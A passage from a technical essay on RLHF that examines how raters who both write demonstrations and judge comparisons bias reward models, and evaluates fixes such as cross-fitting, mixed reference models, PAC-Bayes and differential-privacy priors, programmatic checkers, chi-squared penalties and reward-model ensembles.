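Hiring a new pool of raters usually costs less for demonstrations than for comparisons, especially for a project like Llama 2, which needed so few demonstrations. The saving would be smaller for a project like InstructGPT, where the two jobs were closer in size.

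Two vendors who work from the same guidelines still share any error in them. Avoiding this requires two sets of guidelines, written by people who have not settled the hard cases together, and the two sets will be somewhat less consistent with each other. Developers will probably want one policy on dangerous requests, for example, and accept that a mistake in it affects both models.

They could still give writers and judges different sample answers with the policy, or none, at almost no cost. Parmar and colleagues' small experiment suggests that raters copy such samples.

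### Cross-fitting by rater group

If half a team only writes and the other half only judges, each model learns from half as many people. Cross-fitting, a technique from statistics, uses everyone for both jobs by training twice:

1. Divide the raters into groups A and B, and have both groups write demonstrations and judge comparisons.
2. Fine-tune a reference model on A's demonstrations, train a reward model on B's comparisons, and run reinforcement learning with that pair.
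3. Repeat with the groups reversed.
4. For each conversation, pick one of the two trained models at random.

The average error of this combination is the average of the two models' errors, so limits that hold for both runs also hold for the combination. Merging the two networks into one would reduce the compute needed to run the system, but the limits would not cover the merged model. B's reward model also can't start as a copy of the model trained on A's demonstrations, and later training on everyone's comparisons would undo the separation.

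InstructGPT's five-group test separated the raters' comparisons but not their demonstrations. Its reward models were only slightly less accurate on the group left out, which suggests that a reward model can still be useful to people whose comparisons it was not trained on.

Repeating supervised training and reinforcement learning for InstructGPT would have taken little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) Doing both stages twice would have raised their combined computing from 1.8% to 3.6% of pretraining, and doing them five times would have raised it to about 9%. The increase would be proportionally larger for a developer that uses a larger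 share of its computing for reinforcement learning.

Cross-fitting does not remove biases that come from instructions both groups share. If both groups have read that good answers are humble, both may hedge in 40% of their demonstrations, and both reward models may give hedging a bonus of β. Each run then ends with a model that hedges 64.4% of the time, as it would if the same people had supplied both the demonstrations and the ratings.

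### Measuring distance from a pretrained model

A developer could also measure the KL penalty from the pretrained model, which was not trained on the demonstrations. Training can still start from the supervised model, because the ideal solution depends on the reference and the reward but not on the starting point. If the pretrained model hedges in 10% of the cases where it answers, ideal training with a reward bonus of β for hedging raises this to 23.2%, however much the demonstrators hedged.

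The penalty then also pulls the model away from everything useful that the demonstrations taught. Suppose the pretrained model answers a question properly once in 100 tries and rambles otherwise. Raising that rate to 99% requires a reward gap of 9.2β between answering and rambling, and results in a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. With an error scale of 0.5, the average version of the independent-rater bound is 1.5 points before the model has improved in any other way.

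Ouyang and colleagues tried this reference model for a different reason, to restore InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks, which a stronger KL penalty had not fully done. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. In a test with the 1.3-billion-parameter version, even a coefficient of 2.0, 100 times the default, did not reverse the drops in score. Mixing pretraining text into the training worked better.

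Those benchmarks included reading-comprehension tests with known answers, so the experiment showed whether the model had kept old skills. The researchers did not report whether it hedged less or shared fewer of its raters' tastes, so that question remains open. They could have answered it by counting hedged answers from models they had already trained.

Pretrained models also make mistakes of their own. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the cannonball and the pumpkin, it replied that the ball would bounce off and that pumpkins are strong magnets. Such a reference model is independent of the raters, but staying close to it doesn't guarantee quality. Recent pretraining text may also include answers from earlier chat models, and a model trained on those answers could pick up some habits of the earlier models' raters.

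### Mixing several reference models

A developer with two sets of demonstrations can keep both reference models and penalize distance from each. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what this does. If the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences, with weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to one, the ideal solution is

π ∝ π₁^α₁ · π₂^α₂ · exp(r̂/β)

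The proof shows that the weighted sum equals the KL divergence from a single mixed model, plus a constant that training can't affect. The mixed model is the weighted geometric mean of the two references, rescaled so its probabilities add to one. It gives a response zero probability if either reference does.

The paper also analyzes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. The mixed reference is then the ordinary weighted average of the two references, so it gives some probability to any response that either might give.

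Suppose one group of writers hedges in 10% of demonstrations and another in 40%, and the two groups are weighted equally. The geometric mean of the two references hedges 21.4% of the time, and training with the usual penalty and a reward bonus of β for hedging raises this to 42.5%. That is between the 23.2% and 64.4% that the two references would produce separately. The ordinary average hedges 25% of the time, and training with the forward penalty and the same bonus and β raises this to 50%.

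Geometric mixing helps most with an error that one group makes often and the other almost never. If the rates are 40% and 0.1%, the geometric mixture makes the error 2.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary average. But if only one group knew the right answer to a question, the geometric mixture would rarely give it, and the reward model would have to make it likely again. An ordinary average is safer when the writers have different expertise.

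If both groups hedge 40% of the time, so does either mixture. The independence condition also applies to each part of the mixture, and a reference model trained on the judges' own demonstrations can still reveal their tastes even at half the weight. The paper has no experiments on rater errors, and its guarantees assume that raters' choices follow the true reward. Using a mixture also requires a second set of demonstrations and an extra pass through another model for every response in training.

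### Repairs from PAC-Bayes theory

In RLHF, training the prior on separate data again means splitting the team, because the data has to be separated by rater. Zitouni and colleagues note that a prior for reinforcement learning can depend on earlier data, such as data from previous tasks, and they obtain informative guarantees for simulated control problems. For a language model, data from an earlier project would help only if different people had supplied it, because returning raters bring the same beliefs with them.

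*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes another repair, which is to list the possible priors in advance and prove a bound that covers them all, so that the data can be used to choose one. With M equally weighted candidates, this adds at most ln M nats to the KL term, because the choice can't carry more information than that. A developer could list ten released models as candidate references and let its raters pick one, which would add at most 2.3 nats. At a KL divergence of 5 nats and an error scale of 0.5, adding the full 2.3 nats raises the average limit from 1.58 to 1.91.

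This is inexpensive, and the same raters can even pick the reference and judge the comparisons. But the guarantee holds only if those raters haven't influenced any of the candidates and the developer doesn't fine-tune the chosen model on their demonstrations afterwards.

Dziugaite and Roy, in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, let the prior depend on all the data, but only slightly on each entry. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one entry changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior trained this way still gives a valid bound, with an extra term that grows with ε.

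For shared raters, an entry has to be everything one rater wrote. Suppose there are 40 raters and ε is 0.1 for each:

1. Replacing one rater's demonstrations changes the probability of any particular reference model by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.
2. Replacing all 40, one after another, changes it by a factor of at most e^(40 × 0.1) = e⁴, or about 55.
3. Mutual information is an average of the logarithm of such ratios, so the reference model reveals at most 4 nats about its raters.

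Adding a mutual-information correction of 4 nats raises the average limit from 1.58 to 2.12, with the same error scale and KL divergence as before. This limit covers individual and pool-level errors, but not population-wide error.

If the raters were independent, a theorem that Dziugaite and Roy use would limit the information to about 1.06 nats, allowing an extra 5% probability that the bound fails. But the theorem requires the 40 entries to be independent draws, and shared instructions violate that. The cap of 4 nats doesn't require independence, because it comes from replacing all the raters, however similar they are. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives another general cap, which here is (ε × the number of raters)²/2. That is 8 nats at ε = 0.1, which is looser than 4, but at ε = 0.02 it is 0.32 nats instead of 0.8.

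A reference model can learn very little within 4 nats. Suppose that training on nonsense from the 40 raters would produce a useful assistant once in 1,000 attempts. With real demonstrations, the same private method could succeed at most 55 times in 1,000. Even an estimate of how often the raters hedge would be imprecise. The standard method adds random noise to their average, and at ε = 0.1 with 40 raters the noise has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. A larger team doesn't help if the total stays at 4 nats, because ε has to shrink as the team grows.

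Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the best ε is often much less than one and hard to achieve. They partly relax the requirement by proving that a prior only has to be close to a private one, but nobody appears to have applied this result to a language model's demonstrations.

Private fine-tuning is practical at weaker privacy settings. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect everything one person contributed. The first protects each example strongly enough that the combined guarantee covers all of that person's examples. With about 325 demonstrations per rater, as in InstructGPT, an ε of 0.1 per rater leaves about 0.0003 per demonstration. The second limits each person's influence on every training update and adds noise.

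A developer could protect the comparisons instead, because mutual information is symmetric. A reward model that contains little information about its raters can't share much with their demonstrations, at least through the labels. The usual method flips some labels at random, keeping each one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 (*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, 2025).

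That figure protects a single label. Protecting a rater who made 830 judgments equally well requires an ε of 0.1/830 for each label, and the method would then keep a label with probability 50.003%, almost a coin toss. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the error bound for random flipping gets worse as each rater contributes more labels. Their own method averages each rater's influence before adding noise, so more labels per rater help. On sentiment and summarization tasks, it did better than other methods that protect whole raters. But the error it guarantees can exceed the theoretical minimum for private methods by a factor as large as the number of features in the reward model, which can be in the thousands, so it is unclear how much accuracy must be lost.

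### Estimating each rater's tastes

Instead of separating raters, a developer can try to measure their differences and subtract them. A simple model for pairs of hedged and plain answers is

P(rater i prefers the hedged answer) = σ(Δ + uᵢ)

Here Δ is how much more reward the hedged answer gets than the alternative, and uᵢ is rater i's own preference for hedging. The developer fits both but trains the language model only on Δ.

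Estimating an effect uᵢ for each rater removes individual error but can't remove a preference that all raters share. Adding 1 to every uᵢ and subtracting 1 from Δ, the difference in reward between two answers, leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data can't be used to separate a better answer from a shared preference. Developers usually make the uᵢ average zero, which assigns all of the shared preference to the reward. If hedging doesn't make an answer better but every rater prefers the hedged answer 73% of the time, the fitted model will give that answer a one-point lead and set every rater effect to zero.

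The method also needs several people to judge the same pairs. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a rater who often chooses hedged answers likes hedging or just saw better hedged answers than other raters did. Assigning pairs at random reduces this problem, and having raters judge the same pairs reduces it further. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge, though Ouyang and colleagues suggest that repeated labels would show where raters disagree. Having three people judge a tenth of InstructGPT's 33,207 ranking prompts would have taken about 6,600 more rankings, an increase of 20%.

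The benefit would be small for a team of 40 who share the work evenly, since individual error makes up about 1% of the total in the table above. It would be larger for a dataset like OpenBookQA, where a few people did much of the work. Giving each person equal weight could recover much of the difference, but would also amplify random noise from people who supplied only a few examples.

### Letting a program judge

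For some tasks, a program can replace the raters. It can run code against tests, compare a number with an answer key or check every step of a formal proof. The reward then doesn't depend on what raters like, so the people who wrote the demonstrations can't bias it toward their own tastes. This also removes from the reward any errors that people in general share, which a second pool of raters can't do.

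The best evidence comes from experiments by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in which the model unlearned its demonstrators' mistakes when the judge had the right answers and the KL penalty was weak.

With a perfect checker, a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model helps because staying close to that model mostly preserves its mistakes. If the reference model answers correctly 35% of the time and a right answer earns one point, the formula for ideal training shows that training with a penalty of β = 1 raises accuracy only to 59%, while β = 0.1 raises it to over 99.9%.

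A checker only corrects the parts of an answer it checks. If it looks only at the final number in a solution, it gives hedged and plain explanations the same reward, and a reference model that hedges 40% of the time will keep doing so in its correct answers. Tests can also be incomplete, like the two simple ones that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used to reward programs. Proof checkers are much stricter, but people still have to state the theorem, and a mistake in the statement can make a valid proof useless.

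Many requests have no answer to check. Ouyang and colleagues report that 45.6% of InstructGPT's customer prompts asked for generated text and 11.2% for brainstorming. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up 8%, and open questions another 12.4%. Even if a program could check every answer in the last two groups, it would cover about a fifth of the prompts. These figures date from before people widely used language models for programming, so the checkable share is probably higher now. It is still low for advice and conversation, where raters' tastes matter most.

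When answers can be checked with tests or answer keys, the main work is writing good ones. A developer can then use its second pool of raters only for tasks that need human judgment.

### Why better penalties and ensembles leave the shared error

Some well-known methods against overoptimization look relevant but address a different problem. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence penalizes large departures from the reference model too weakly. They add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

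χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

Squaring adds a very large penalty for turning a rare response into a common one, and a reward model has seen few examples of rare responses. Their version of DPO adds the squaring by changing one line of the objective.

They tested the new method on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to compare the results with a baseline. At β = 0.05, after one pass over the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO fell to 0.5% after four passes, while the new method was at 51.6%.

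The new method makes training more robust, but its guarantee assumes that the comparisons follow the true reward. If they do, the reward model's error on the reference model's responses shrinks as the data grow, and the chi-squared penalty controls how much of the remaining error carries over to the trained model. But if all the raters like hedging, collecting more data only reinforces that preference in the reward model, and hedged answers incur little penalty because the reference model often produces them.

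In the hedging example, when the reference model hedges 40% of the time, adding the chi-squared penalty with the same β lowers the trained model's hedging from 64.4% to 52.2%. With the independent writers' reference model, which hedges 10% of the time, it lowers the rate from 23.2% to 14.9%. Like a stronger KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty limits how much hedging training adds but doesn't remove the 40% that was there at the start.

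Ensembles have a similar limitation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They rewarded each response with the lowest of the five scores, or with the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Picking the best of many responses with an ensemble raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, these two methods prevented overoptimization with a KL coefficient of 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2.

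The five models differed only in their random errors. If model i's score is r* + c + uᵢ, where r* is the correct score, c is the error all five learned from the raters, and uᵢ is the model's own random error, then the lowest score is r* + c plus the smallest uᵢ, which still includes c. The disagreement between the models depends only on the uᵢ, so it can't reveal c.

An ensemble could reduce c if each reward model learned from a different rater pool. Suppose one pool's model scores hedged answers at 0.5 and plain ones at −0.5, and the other pool's model does the reverse. If the ensemble uses the lower score, both kinds of answer get −0.5, so training no longer favors either. This result depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each model's scores, because comparisons don't determine it. Training would also still reward any taste that both pools share. The ensemble needs about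 as much computing as an ordinary one, so most of the extra cost is paying for the second pool.
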